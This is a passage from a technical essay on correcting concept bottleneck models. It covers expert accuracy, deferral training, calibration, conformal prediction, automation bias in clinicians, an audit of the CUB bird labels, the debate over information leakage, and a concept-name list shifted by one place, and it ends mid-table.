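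Seeing a model's predictions first may affect how people correct them. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia's biomedical informatics department, describes research in which physicians deferred more to an AI system when they saw its recommendation before forming their own view. Correctable models usually show their predictions first, as they did in the studies by Bogani and colleagues and by Furby and colleagues. A designer could instead ask the dermatologist whether she sees a blue-white veil and reveal the model's value only after she has answered. She would have to answer for every concept, including those the model already had right, so this would be practical only if the list were short.

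## When the expert errs or the model's confidence misleads

A dermatologist who judges whether a lesion has a blue-white veil before seeing the model's value can't be swayed by that value, but she can still misjudge the lesion. If the model was right, her override replaces a correct value with a wrong one. Her overrides make the concept values more accurate overall only if she is right more often than the model on the concepts she overrides.

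### The break-even point

On a yes-or-no concept, an expert's answer changes something only when it differs from the model's, and then exactly one of the two is right. Let e be the expert's accuracy and m the model's. If they make their mistakes independently, the expert is right in

e(1 − m) / [e(1 − m) + m(1 − e)]

of their disagreements. This share exceeds one half exactly when e is greater than m.

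The Matryoshka model predicts its first eight bird concepts with 92.4% accuracy. If an expert's errors are independent of the model's, an expert who is 95% accurate would be right in 61% of her disagreements with it, and one who is 90% accurate would be right in only 43%. The table shows what happens if each expert replaces all eight values, assuming that errors on different concepts are also independent.

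| Source of the eight values | Accuracy per concept | Wrong values per photograph | Photographs with all eight right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 92.4% | 0.61 | 53% |
| Expert | 95% | 0.40 | 66% |
| Expert | 90% | 0.80 | 43% |

The last column is only a rough guide, because real errors tend to cluster in difficult photographs. With the same average accuracy, the model could get all eight values right in 39% to 92% of photographs, depending on how the errors cluster. The number of wrong values doesn't depend on the clustering.

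The 90% expert can still help if she replaces only the concepts that the model predicts badly. Suppose the model is 70% accurate on one of the eight concepts and 95.6% accurate on the other seven, which keeps its average at 92.4%. If she replaces only the weak one, the number of wrong values falls from 0.61 to 0.41, almost as low as when the 95% expert replaced all eight.

An experiment in *Measuring What Matters* shows the same effect. The task was to sort cartoon robots into two invented types using seven concepts, such as head shape. The model recognised knees no better than chance. A simulated expert, who was 80% accurate on every concept, made corrections, starting with the uncertain concepts most likely to change the label.

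| Concepts corrected per robot | Perfect expert | 80% accurate expert |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.5% | 84.5% |
| Up to one | 91.8% | 88.6% |
| Up to three | 91.8% | 86.6% |
| All uncertain ones | 92.0% | 86.0% |

The fallible expert helped most by making a single correction, and further corrections undid part of the gain. This is probably because the first correction often went to the knees, where 80% accuracy easily beats chance, while later ones went to concepts the model already predicted well.

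A language model that corrected concepts from the images was also about 80% accurate overall, but it did no better than chance on the knees. It recovered only 11% of the possible gain from perfect corrections, compared with 42% for the simulated expert. When the researchers swapped the two sets of answers for the knees alone, their gains also swapped. An expert's average accuracy is therefore a poor guide to her value as a corrector. A hospital would need to know her accuracy on the findings that the model being corrected gets wrong.

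Developers can also accidentally remove most of the benefit of correction. In the same experiment, a plausible-looking constraint on the model's weights stopped it from using the knees. Its accuracy without corrections rose, so the change would have looked like an improvement on a standard test. But correcting every concept now raised accuracy by only one or two points, instead of about eight.

### Learning when to ask

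An expert rarely knows where a model is weak, so some researchers train the model to choose which cases to hand to a person, which is called deferral. *Deferring Concept Bottleneck Models* (Pugnana, Massidda and colleagues, 2025) gives each concept and the label its own classifier with an extra output, "defer". When a classifier defers, a person supplies the value.

The training aims to minimise a count of costs over all concepts and the label:

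- 1 if the model answers and is wrong
- λ if it defers and the person is right
- λ + 1 if it defers and the person is wrong

The penalty for asking the expert is λ, a number between 0 and 1, so the model should defer when its chance of being wrong exceeds the expert's by more than λ. If the model would misjudge the veil on 30% of lesions like this one and the dermatologist on 10%, the model should ask her if λ is below 0.2. When λ = 0, this is the break-even rule above, applied to each input separately.

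A count like this changes in jumps, which makes it impractical to minimise directly. Pugnana and colleagues therefore train each classifier on a smooth substitute:

loss = −ln p(true value) − (1 − λ) · R · ln p(defer) − λ · (1 − R) · Σ ln p(v)

Here p is the probability the classifier gives to each output, and R is 1 if the person's recorded answer was right and 0 if wrong. The sum runs over the possible values v of the concept. The first term rewards a right answer, and the second rewards deferring when the person is right. The third moves probability away from deferring when the person is wrong. Pugnana and colleagues prove that the best solution for this loss is also a best solution for the original count, provided the classifiers train independently and share no trainable weights.

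The model learns whether to defer to an expert but cannot choose which one, because each concept has one assigned expert. Training also requires that expert's answers. If a less experienced colleague takes over the shift, the model will keep deferring as if the original expert were still there.

On synthetic data with a perfect expert, deferral raised accuracy a great deal, but the expert did much of the work:

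| Price of asking, λ | Right labels | Labels the model decided | Concepts the model decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 98.0% | 65% | 24% |
| 0.20 | 88.6% | 95% | 48% |
| 0.30 | 83.8% | 99% | 80% |
| 0.50 | 83.0% | 100% | 100% |

At λ = 0.20, the expert supplied more than half of the concepts, but the gain over a model with no expert input was less than six points.

To test fallible experts on the bird photographs, Pugnana and colleagues simulated people's concept answers from the uncertainty that the original annotators had recorded. With these experts, concept accuracy levelled off at around 95%, and a model that could defer concepts did no better than one that could defer only the species. Overall accuracy was high at low values of λ because a simulated person who always knew the species identified nearly all the birds.

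Deferring the label to a person does help when the concept list is incomplete. In a test on small images of animals and vehicles, the concepts couldn't separate deer from cats. With no penalty for deferring, a model that could defer both concepts and labels reached 98.4% accuracy, while the person still decided fewer than one label in five. Models that could defer only concepts or only labels reached 91% to 92%.

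For one sparrow, the model deferred on five of the 112 concepts, and the answers corrected the predicted species. But like the uncertainty rules, deferral tends to pick features that are hard for anyone to see. The five included the bird's back, which was barely visible in the photograph, and in two other examples the simulated person got such hidden features wrong.

A simpler form of deferral leaves a case undecided when the label's probability is too close to 0.5, and a person then verifies a few concepts. *Measuring What Matters* tried this on images of completed Sudoku boards, with 27 concepts for whether each row, column and block was valid. The model had to be right on 99% of the boards it decided. It decided 80% of legible boards alone, and 84% once a person had verified up to three concepts on each undecided board.

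With blurrier images, the model decided only 59% of boards on its own. Each concept detector lost only a few points of accuracy, but the share of boards with at least one wrong concept rose from a quarter to more than half. The researchers calibrated the label probabilities before setting the threshold, because a threshold guarantees little if the probabilities are wrong.

### Calibration error and confident mistakes

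To measure calibration, a developer sorts N predictions into groups by their confidence and compares each group's confidence with its accuracy. The usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE):

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) · |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Group b contains n_b predictions, accuracy_b is the share that are right, and confidence_b is their average confidence. For a yes-or-no concept with score ĉ, the confidence is the larger of ĉ and 1 − ĉ.

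Here is an invented example with 1,000 concept values, of which 92.4% are right:

| Confidence | Values | Average confidence | Accuracy | Wrong values | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–70% | 60 | 60% | 60% | 24 | 0.000 |
| 70–90% | 120 | 82% | 80% | 24 | 0.002 |
| 90–100% | 820 | 99% | 96.6% | 28 | 0.020 |
| Total | 1,000 | | 92.4% | 76 | 0.022 |

Even with an ECE as low as 0.022, a rule that shows the expert only values below 90% confidence hides 28 of the 76 errors, or 37%. The model's stated confidence implies only about 8 errors among the hidden values, and those 8 would stay hidden even with perfect calibration. Choosing concepts by expected change has the same weakness.

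Showing the expert every value wouldn't necessarily help. If she is 90% accurate, she would reduce the errors in the two lower-confidence groups from 48 to 18. But if she also replaced the 820 confident values, errors there would rise from 28 to 82. She would have to be more than 96.6% accurate on those values to improve them. A more practical safeguard is to have several experts review a random sample of the confident values together. They would miss most of the 28 errors, but they could check whether values given 99% confidence are correct 99% of the time.

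The average can also hide a useless concept. If 2% of lesions have a veil and the model gives every lesion a 2% chance of having one, its veil scores are perfectly calibrated, yet it never detects a veil. Developers should therefore check each concept separately, measuring both its ECE and how often the model misses it.

Some recent methods try to improve concept scores during training. *Addressing Concept Mislabeling in Concept Bottleneck Models Through Preference Optimization* (2025) uses a training objective meant to make the scores better estimates of probability. With this objective, correcting the most uncertain concepts first worked better than it did in competing models, except on animal images, where one competing model did better after about eight corrections. An expert who follows this order still reaches the model's confident errors last.

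*Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025) instead ranks concepts by how much correcting each would move the prediction towards a different label, and looks for the smallest set of corrections that would change the label. A dermatologist who suspects melanoma could use such a list to see which values would have to be wrong for the model's diagnosis to change, including values the model is sure of. She would have to check them against the photograph, because the list doesn't show whether they are wrong.

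### Sets of possible answers

Conformal prediction replaces a model's confidence score with a set of answers that contains the true one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. The method computes an error score for each of a set of calibration examples with known answers, typically 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the true answer. With 99 examples and a 90% target, the limit is the 90th smallest error score. For a new case, the method scores each possible answer the same way and keeps those whose score is within the limit.

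Suppose the limit for the lesion model is 0.85, so an answer stays in the set if the model gives it a probability of at least 0.15. The value for several colours is 0.2, so both "present" and "absent" stay, and the dermatologist knows she should look. The value for the veil is 0.1, so only "absent" stays, although the lesion has a veil. The guarantee still holds, because it allows one miss in ten on average and doesn't ensure that any particular confident answer is right.

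Long lists of concepts make the guarantee harder to use. To cover all eight concepts at once with 90% probability, the standard approach covers each one with 98.75% probability. For 112 concepts, each needs 99.91%, and many sets would then contain both answers.

Covering the label alone isn't enough either. *Concise and Logically Consistent Conformal Sets for Neuro-Symbolic Concept-Based Models* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2026) studies models that apply fixed logical rules to predicted concepts. One such model reads two handwritten digits and adds them. If its set of possible sums contains only 9, ten pairs of digits remain possible, so the user learns little about the digits even if the sum is trustworthy. These models can also learn the wrong concepts and still get the label right, since training often checks only the label.

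Bortolotti and colleagues build one set for the concepts and one for the labels. They remove every combination of concepts that leads to no label in the label set, and every label that no remaining combination supports. One round is enough to make the two sets consistent. The guarantee weakens if the rules are wrong or incomplete, which matters for an ordinary CBM because it learns its rule from data.

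Corrections also violate the guarantee's assumption that new cases resemble the calibration examples, because a list that an expert has partly overwritten does not resemble an untouched one. To get valid label sets after correction, a developer would need calibration examples that experts have corrected in the same way.

### The label's confidence after a correction

Setting the veil to 1 raised the lesion model's probability of melanoma from 0.34 to 0.83. Even if the dermatologist is certain about the veil, 0.83 may be wrong. Perhaps only 65 in 100 lesions that reach this value after a correction are melanomas. This could happen even with well-calibrated concept scores, because the error would lie in how the label predictor combines them. The label probabilities could also be well calibrated before correction and not after, because the correction gives the label predictor a different kind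 of input.

Accuracy is a poor check on this, since it ignores how confident a prediction is. Lai, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Harm Misleads*, used the negative log-likelihood, −ln of the probability the model gives to the true label. It is lowest for confident right answers and highest for confident wrong ones. They split the effect of corrections into two parts:

loss after correction = loss before correction + harm − useful gain

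Harm is the average rise in loss across corrections, with those that don't raise it counted as zero. Useful gain is the average fall, counted the same way. A model that barely responds to corrections shows little harm and little gain. A model that starts with worse predictions can also appear safer, because its predictions have less room to get worse.

Lai and colleagues tested this on three sets of breast ultrasound images. A radiologist and a sonographer labeled the concepts, and a senior reader settled disagreements. The study compared training for the worst possible correction with training for the average one. Measured from the same starting predictions, worst-case training reduced harm in all 21 comparisons but reduced useful gain by more. On one dataset, harm fell by 0.039 and gain by 0.073. Selecting the model with less harm would therefore have favored the one that made worse use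 of the radiologist's answers.

The same check weakens the case for the penalty on harmful corrections that Verghese and colleagues proposed. In their bird models, which had a side channel, the penalty cut the share of sampled correction orders with a harmful step from 91.2% to 51.4%, with almost no loss of accuracy. Lai and colleagues reproduced the improvement but found that the penalty also raised the negative log-likelihood in all 80 concept lists they tried, mostly before any correction. About half of the increase disappeared when they rescaled the models' confidence.

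Multiplying the unpenalised models' response to every correction by a small factor, typically 0.13, matched the penalised models' largest partial harm and gave better label probabilities before, during and after correction. The penalised models still had fewer harmful orders, 45% against 61%, but much of their apparent safety came from a weaker response to the expert.

The differences on the bird data were small, and the ultrasound models predicted concepts poorly. On a separate set of 146 ultrasound cases, the result was in the same direction but could have been due to chance. All the corrections were simulated. Developers should measure label probabilities before and after correction on cases with known outcomes, and report calibration separately for the corrected cases.

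### When the system withholds its advice

If a model's confident mistakes can mislead people, hiding its likely mistakes might protect them. This approach, called selective prediction, is meant to reduce automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested it with 259 clinicians from nine US states.

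The clinicians read case descriptions based on 45 real patients with acute respiratory failure. Each patient could have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), any combination of these or none. The clinicians judged each diagnosis and chose treatments for three cases without AI, then for six with it. In the cases with AI, 125 clinicians saw a score for every diagnosis. The other 134 saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of predictions likely to mislead them.

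Jabbour and colleagues used the known diagnoses, not the model's confidence, to decide which predictions to withhold. They hid 28 of the 135 predictions, and the model was only about 10% accurate on those 28. A real system wouldn't have the known diagnoses, so it would have to rely on something like confidence scores and would let confident mistakes through. The table covers only the diagnoses with these misleading predictions.

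| | No AI | Wrong predictions shown | Predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Needed treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |

The clinicians' accuracy fell by 12 points when they saw wrong predictions, which is the measured effect of automation bias here. Withholding those predictions restored about five points, though the paper reports no direct test of that difference. Accuracy improved because clinicians gave fewer unneeded treatments, almost returning to the original level. But they still missed needed treatments as often as when they saw the wrong predictions, and significantly more often than without AI. Jabbour and colleagues note that undertreating respiratory failure may do more harm than overtreating it.

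They suggest two explanations for the missed treatments but tested neither. Clinicians may have read a deferral as a sign that the patient didn't have the condition, even though they had to confirm beforehand that it didn't mean this. Or the diagnoses with visible scores may have come to mind more easily than the others. Fatigue or haste might also explain part of the rise, since everyone did the cases without AI first and missed treatments rose by about the same amount in both groups afterwards.

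Missed treatments rose by 13 points among clinicians who had never used such a tool in practice and by 2 points among those who had. The experienced users were also older and more often physicians, so experience with AI may not explain their smaller increase. Clinicians rated the cases as slightly harder when the system withheld predictions.

The participants had no concepts to correct, but a concept display could cause the same problem. If a screen shows scores for border and colour but leaves the veil for the dermatologist to judge, she may take the missing score to mean that there is no veil. Simulations of deferral leave out this possibility. In Pugnana and colleagues' simulations, the person answers a deferred concept exactly as she would have without the model.

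## What an audit of the bird dataset found

In most published correction experiments, a simulated expert copies its answers from the labels of CUB, a dataset of bird photographs. In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) examined those labels and the models that learn from them. They asked whether models that identify 70% or more of the birds do so through features a person could see in the photograph, and concluded that much of the accuracy comes from elsewhere.

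### One row of answers per species

The 2020 majority vote gave every photograph of a species the same 112 concept values. A model that recognises the species from any cue can therefore score 100% on concepts by outputting that species' values, without examining the beak or wings. Concept accuracy can't distinguish such a model from one that finds each feature in the photograph.

Saralajew and colleagues compared these class-level labels with the image-level labels, which record what a crowdworker saw in each photograph. The two agree on about 82% of image-concept pairs. Keeping only the answers that workers marked as definite discards almost half of the pairs but raises agreement only to about 84%, so hesitant guesses are not the main cause of disagreement. Often the bird's pose hides the feature. Males and females of a species can also look different, and the vote keeps only the form that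 is more common in the photographs. Some workers made mistakes, such as describing a bird's body and tail when the picture shows only its head. In nearly two-thirds of the disagreements, the worker saw a feature that the class-level label marks as absent.

Even the 82% figure makes the labels look more reliable than they are, because most features are absent from most birds. One model tested in *SUB* (Bader, Girrbach and colleagues, 2025) detected almost none of the features added to artificial bird images, yet it got 79% of the bird dataset's concept values right, presumably by answering "absent" nearly every time. Across the 17 features that Bader and colleagues compared, crowdworkers agreed with the class-level label only 57.5% of the time when it marked a feature as present.

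Saralajew and colleagues then trained classifiers to name the species from the workers' answers alone. The best one, a small neural network, identified 37.5% of the birds. The class-level values of the same 112 concepts identify every bird, because each species has a different combination of values.

This changes how to read the correction experiments. In 2020, and again with the Matryoshka model, accuracy rose as an oracle filled in values from the species' row. If a person had instead entered all 112 values as a crowdworker saw them, no classifier in the audit could have got more than 37.5% accuracy from them. A plain CBM trained on the workers' labels reached 58% with no corrections, so correcting every value would have made it less accurate. An experienced birdwatcher should do better than a single crowdworker. The auditors treat 37% as the middle of a rough range, not a ceiling, partly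 because a photograph contains degrees of evidence that a yes-or-no label leaves out.

Shin and colleagues warn that majority voting can also make a model less fair. In a medical dataset, the same procedure would erase any finding that appears in only a minority of patients with a disease.

### How a concept score comes to reveal the species

In a standard image network such as ResNet50, each feature can depend on most of the photograph, so a score for "curved beak" may depend on the tail or the lake behind the bird. Saralajew and colleagues compared ResNet50 with BagNet, whose features each depend on one small square of the image. They trained both networks to predict only class-level concepts, then froze the concept scores and fitted a probe, here a weighted sum of the scores, to predict the species. A more accurate probe indicates that the scores contain more information about the species.

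| What each feature can draw on | Concept accuracy | Species accuracy of the probe |
|---|---|---|
| Most or all of the image | 95.8% | 72% |
| 33 × 33 pixels | 90.4% | 43% |
| 17 × 17 pixels | 84.0% | 32% |
| 9 × 9 pixels | 76.2% | 16% |

The images are 224 pixels wide, so even the largest square covers only about 2% of each one. Restricting the network to such squares lowered species accuracy by 29 points, and the auditors conclude that most of the species information in ordinary concept scores comes from outside the local patch. None of these networks was trained on species labels, so the sequential training that Chen and colleagues used in their leakage check doesn't keep species information out of concept scores.

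Some of the drop has an innocent explanation, since a small square may not show the whole pattern of a wing, and the networks predicted concepts less accurately as the squares shrank. The two designs also differ in more than their field of view. For these reasons, Saralajew and colleagues offer the comparison as evidence about the mechanism but don't claim that it explains the whole drop.

Training on species labels increases the species information in the scores. When the auditors added this training to the network with 33-pixel squares, the probe's accuracy rose from 43% to 55%, while concept accuracy fell from 90% to 71%.

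The usual way of computing a score can also let species information in. A typical network describes the image with one list of numbers, g, and each concept has its own list of weights, w:

score = w · g = |w| × |g| × cos θ

The angle θ measures how well the image matches the concept, and |g| is the size of the image's numbers. A large |g| can push many scores to their extremes at once. In a standard CBM, the sizes |w| and |g| accounted for 99.7% of the variation in scores and the match for only 0.3%. When the auditors fixed both sizes, species accuracy fell from 39.8% to 3.4%. The whole-image network in the table also ignored size, so a model doesn't necessarily need it. That network seems to have managed without size because it computed a separate list of features for each concept.

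The 43% in the table is fairly close to the 37.5% that the workers' answers support. Saralajew and colleagues take this to mean that, with the extra routes closed, concept scores carry about as much species information as the annotations do. The match may be partly a coincidence, because the 43% comes from class-level training and the same network trained on the workers' labels reached only 25%.

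Even when the amount of information is similar, the information itself may differ. With BagNet, the auditors could trace each score to the square that produced it, so they counted how often that square lay within about 34 pixels of the body part named in the concept.

| Body part | Trained on class-level labels | Trained on image-level labels |
|---|---|---|
| Head and bill | 80% | 59% |
| Body | 18% | 46% |
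| Wing | 21% | 39% |
| Tail | 1% | 8% |
| Leg | 3% | 4% |

With class-level labels, the network mostly used the head to predict the labels for wings, bodies and tails. The head is the best clue to the species, and the species determines every label, so the head predicts "striped wing" at least as well as the wing does. Image-level labels weaken this shortcut because two photographs of the same species can have different labels. They helped little with tails and legs, which are small and often near the edge of the bird.

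### Concept embedding models

A concept embedding model (CEM) gives each concept two vectors, which are short lists of numbers. One stands for "present" and the other for "absent", and the model computes both afresh from every image. It also computes a probability p that the concept is present, and mixes the two:

vector passed on = p × (present vector) + (1 − p) × (absent vector)

The label predictor reads the mixed vectors, while the user sees only the probability p. If the model gives a black wing a probability of 0.1, the mixed vector is one part "present" and nine parts "absent". When an expert marks the wing as present, the pure "present" vector replaces that mixture. *Concept Embedding Models* also describes replacing some predicted probabilities with the true values at random during training, so that the model would respond to corrections.

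In the audit, each vector has 16 numbers, so the 112 concepts give the label predictor 1,792 numbers. Training requires the vectors to indicate whether the concept is present, but doesn't prevent them from carrying other information about the bird. This is why a CEM can stay accurate with a short concept list, and why its decisions may depend on information that the displayed probabilities don't show.

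Saralajew and colleagues tested this with probes. If a CEM's predictions are based on its concept scores, a probe given only those scores should perform about as well as the model.

| | Model's own accuracy | Probe on concept scores | Probe on vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| CEM, class-level labels | 76.9% | 69.7% | 75.0% |
| Plain CBM, class-level labels | 72.6% | 69.0% | – |
| CEM, image-level labels | 67.5% | 52.2% | 68.6% |
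| Plain CBM, image-level labels | 58.2% | 57.2% | – |

With image-level labels, the CEM loses 15 points when the probe uses only its scores, and a probe on the vectors recovers all of them, so the missing information must be in the vectors. The evidence is weaker with class-level labels, where the CEM's gap is 7.2 points. The plain CBM has a gap too, of 3.6 points, even though its label predictor gets information about the image only through the scores. Something else, such as the way the auditors fitted the probe, must have caused the CBM's gap, and it may explain part of the CEM's.

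Rounding scores to yes or no is a common remedy for leakage. Rounding the CEM's scores cut the probe's accuracy by 13 points with image-level labels, but by only 0.1 points with class-level labels. A rounded list of class-level concepts still encodes the species. On average, it differed from the nearest species' row in about 4 of 112 values, whereas a crowdworker's answers for a photograph differ from the row of the bird's own species in about 20.

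### Blurring a wing

The auditors also blurred the body part that a concept names and measured how far the concept's score fell. If a model finds "striped wing" by looking at the wing, blurring the wing should lower the score more than blurring some other area does.

Blurring the body part that a concept describes lowered the concept's score in the CEM by only 0.034 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. Blurring an unrelated body part lowered it by 0.031, and blurring a random area by 0.017. Yet blurring the described part changed the predicted species in 19.4% of the 25,994 image-concept pairs. Someone checking the concept scores would have seen almost no change, even though the prediction changed. The paper gives no such figure for random areas, so it is unclear how much of the 19.4% depends on which part was blurred.

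The network with 33-pixel squares responded far more strongly. Its scores, which run from −1 to 1, fell by 0.437 when the auditors hid the named part and by 0.082 when they hid a random area. Most of this response came from concepts about the head, whose scores fell by 0.755, compared with 0.135 for concepts about the rest of the bird.

Correcting a score that doesn't depend on the body part it names could make the model's prediction worse. If the "curved beak" score tracks the look of the whole bird, the label predictor learns to treat it as evidence of species. When an expert inspects the beak and changes the score, the label predictor treats that correction as evidence about the species. For example, if most photographs of red-winged blackbirds show the black males, the species' row will list the wings as black, and a birdwatcher who correctly enters brown for a female will push the model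 away from the right answer.

Saralajew and colleagues tested whether scores depend on the evidence an expert would look at, which is a precondition for correction, but they did not test corrections themselves. Their audit doesn't contradict the finding that simulated corrections raise accuracy on these birds, often by a lot. In those simulations, the oracle enters values from the species' row, so it uses the same coding as the label predictor, while a person looking at the photograph may not.

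Bader and colleagues found similar problems using 38,400 artificial images they generated of 33 bird species, each with one feature altered, such as a blue jay with a yellow crown. People identified the new feature 94% of the time. The best concept model, a CEM, identified it 45.7% of the time, and a plain CBM did so 40.8% of the time. The CBM also still predicted the removed feature about half the time. For the altered blue jay, it output the exact row of values for an ordinary blue jay.

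The paper describes these detection rates as worse than chance, which is a little unfair because the two rates need to be read together. A model that answered "absent" to everything would detect no new features, but it would also never report a removed one. The CEM did better than the plain CBM on both rates, which is hard to reconcile with the CEM's tiny response to blurring. Training on image-level labels didn't help, and the plain CBM's detection rate fell to 32.8%. Better labels may be necessary for scores that track what is visible, but these results suggest they are not enough.

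### Should designers remove leakage?

Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, argue that leakage makes correction unsafe. They describe a model that recommends cancer treatment from a tissue sample, using concepts such as tumour grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which is not one of the model's concepts. In training, the model may learn to encode signs of spread in the grade score. A clinician who then corrects the grade unknowingly changes the information about spread too, and the recommendation shifts for reasons unrelated to grade.

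They measure leakage by comparing what a predicted concept ĉ reveals about the label y with what the true concept c reveals:

leakage score = max(0, [I(ĉ; y) − I(c; y)] / H(y))

As before, I is mutual information and H is uncertainty. The score is the average over all concepts, and a companion score measures what concepts reveal about each other. Ordinary accuracy can miss leakage completely. In one experiment, two models of simple 3D shapes had nearly identical accuracy on concepts and labels. After the researchers corrected every concept, one model was as accurate as the true concepts allow, and the other fell 67 percentage points short of that. Across eight datasets, models with higher leakage scores generally lost more accuracy under correction. The correlation was 0.72 on the bird dataset but only 0.49 on a set of skin-lesion images, so a low score does not guarantee that a model will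 stay accurate when its concepts are corrected.

The formula can also miss a fault on the bird data. A model that recognised every species and copied out that species' row of concept labels would have a leakage score of exactly zero, because its concept values would match the labels perfectly, even if none of the values came from the feature they name. The audit's blurring tests were designed to find this fault, so a developer needs both kinds of test.

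Parisini and colleagues are especially critical of CEMs and say they may be unsuitable for high-risk uses. They found that strengthening the concept training made the vectors carry more information about other concepts. In the bird dataset, they also found that the vector matching the truth contained more information about the species than the other vector. A correction always selects the matching vector, so it could improve the prediction partly by giving the model more information about the species, regardless of what the concept means. If so, a good result under simulated correction is weak evidence that a CEM uses concepts as a person would. An expert who answered wrongly would also select the less informative vector, which might make mistakes more harmful.

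They advise developers to train several classifiers on the true concepts before building anything. If even a flexible classifier can't predict the label well, the list of concepts is probably incomplete. If no further concepts are available, they say, the developer should conclude that the task doesn't suit a concept-based model.

Mateo Espinosa Zarlenga, first author of the CEM paper, rejects that advice in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*. Real concept lists are almost always incomplete, so a model with no leakage will usually be inaccurate, and few people will use it. With the bird list cut to 22 concepts, a model with almost no leakage identified 47.6% of the birds, while one with a side channel of 500 values identified 73.3% and improved more under correction. The two predicted the concepts about equally well.

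The position paper calls leakage benign if it meets two conditions. The first is sufficiency, meaning that the extra values R hold whatever the image X reveals about the label beyond the true concepts C:

I(Y; R | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C)

The other is localisation, which here refers to places in the model, not in the photograph. The information a concept carries about the label must be in the part of the model that a correction changes, not spread through the side channel. Espinosa Zarlenga concedes that some leaky models almost stop responding to corrections when the concept list is incomplete, unless their training rewards good predictions after correction. Such training even made an ordinary network correctable. Without being trained to predict concepts, 22 of its units came to track them fairly well.

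He also compared how the side-channel model and the model with almost no leakage weigh their inputs. Of the five inputs with the largest weights for each species, the two models shared 4.3 on average, nearly as many as two leak-free models trained from different random starting points. The side-channel model therefore gives its largest weights to mostly the same concepts, but this doesn't show how much of the decision those concepts account for, since 500 small weights can add up to more than five large ones.

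Both sides accept that leakage can ruin corrections and that incomplete lists encourage it, which is more agreement than their titles suggest. They differ over whether an incomplete list is a reason to abandon the project. For oversight, the answer depends on what the expert has to do. A radiologist who only wants to pass on a finding may gain from the more accurate leaky model. One who has to judge whether the diagnosis follows from the findings can't do so if half of the reasons are in the side channel. But with a leak-free model and the same short list, the diagnosis she was judging would often be wrong.

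Whether models need leakage on the bird dataset depends on the labels. Espinosa Zarlenga treats the full list of 112 concepts as complete because every species has its own row. Saralajew and colleagues call the same list incomplete because only 37.5% of the birds can be identified from what people saw in the photographs. Both are right about the labels they have in mind. The auditors also agree that leakage can be benign, and ask only that developers find out where the extra accuracy comes from before attributing it to the concepts.

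In October 2026, Verghese and colleagues published a proof that the two conditions don't guarantee helpful corrections. The team came from both sides of the dispute and included Espinosa Zarlenga and a co-author of the 2025 critique. Their proof uses an example in which a disease grade from 0 to 3 equals C + 2U, where C is a listed yes-or-no concept and U is a missing one. The side channel stores only whether U differs from the model's prediction of C, not U itself.

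Suppose a patient has C = 1, U = 1 and a true grade of 3, but the model wrongly predicts C = 0. The side channel records that the predicted C differs from U, so the model correctly infers that U is 1 and gives a grade of 0 + 2 = 2. An expert then corrects C to 1. The side channel still records a difference, so the model now infers that U is 0 and gives a grade of 1. The expert's correction was right, but it increased the error in the grade from 1 to 2.

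In this example, localisation holds exactly, and sufficiency comes arbitrarily close to holding as the model's errors on C become rarer. Yet a heavier weight on U can make the harm arbitrarily large. The position paper already says that the two conditions aren't enough, because the label predictor also has to use the information properly. But the label predictor in the proof is the natural one for uncorrected cases, where nobody changes C without updating the side channel.

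## Checking and repairing the concept list and its labels

An expert who corrects a concept relies on its name. If the name on the screen is wrong, the expert's accurate answer gives the model a wrong value. It therefore makes sense to start a concept-set audit by checking the names, as the published ranking of the Matryoshka model's bird concepts shows.

### A list of names shifted by one place

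Chen and colleagues print a name for each of their 112 bird concepts. The list has orange bills, wings and foreheads, but nothing brown, white or yellow, which is odd for bird features.

The dataset's own list explains the oddity. *Source code for torch_concepts.data.datasets.cub*, from the PyTorch Concepts software library for concept models, gives all 312 attribute names in order and the positions of the 112 that Koh and colleagues kept. Of those 112, 36 are brown, white or yellow. Each name in the published ranking is the one just before the correct name in the dataset's list. That list puts orange before black and black before white, so a black bill appears as an orange bill and white underparts appear as black underparts. The likely cause is a common programming error in which positions that count from 0 are read as if they counted from 1, since this gives exactly the published names.

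The relevance scores provide a separate check on the labels. The last concept in the ranking separates about 7 species from the other 193 and is labelled "orange eyes". Koh and colleagues kept only attributes that at least ten species had, so a feature found in 7 species couldn't be on the list. The next name in the dataset's list, "black eyes", would fit, since 193 species could well have them.

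Suppose a model is given an image of a small perching bird that is black above and white below, with rounded wings, a plain back and tail, and a black bill of the "all-purpose" shape. It correctly gives each of the first eight concepts a value of 1. A birdwatcher then checks them against the printed names.

| Printed name | What the model learned | Right value | Value she enters |
|---|---|---|---|
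| Perching-like shape | Solid back | 1 | 1 |
| Orange bill | Black bill | 1 | 0 |
| Black underparts | White underparts | 1 | 0 |
| Orange upperparts | Black upperparts | 1 | 0 |
| Buff belly | Rounded wings | 1 | 0 |
| Spatulate bill | All-purpose bill | 1 | 0 |
| Multi-coloured back | Solid tail | 1 | 0 |
| Large size | Small size | 1 | 0 |

The birdwatcher answers every question correctly, but her answers make seven of the eight values wrong, whereas leaving the list alone would have done no damage.

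Nothing suggests that the wrong names affected the paper's accuracy figures. The simulated expert copies values by position and doesn't use the names, so such experiments also can't reveal this kind of error. Reading the list might not reveal it either, because 42 of the 112 printed names belong to concepts that Koh and colleagues kept. "Black underparts" is one of these names, but here it labels the wrong concept. Real users have seen similar errors. Bogani and colleagues' participants were shown "crested head" for a concept that the model had learned as "brown crown".

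Checking that the names are correct isn't enough, because a concept's score might not follow the feature it is named for. The altered bird images that Bader and colleagues generated allow a more direct test. If an auditor adds a yellow crown to an image of a blue jay and the "yellow crown" score doesn't rise, the name is misleading even if it matches the dataset's list.

### What to ask about each concept

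An audit of a concept set has to check more than the concepts' names. Only someone who knows the subject can answer most of the audit's questions, and a developer can turn each question into a test.

| Question | How to check | Example of a fault |
|---|---|---|
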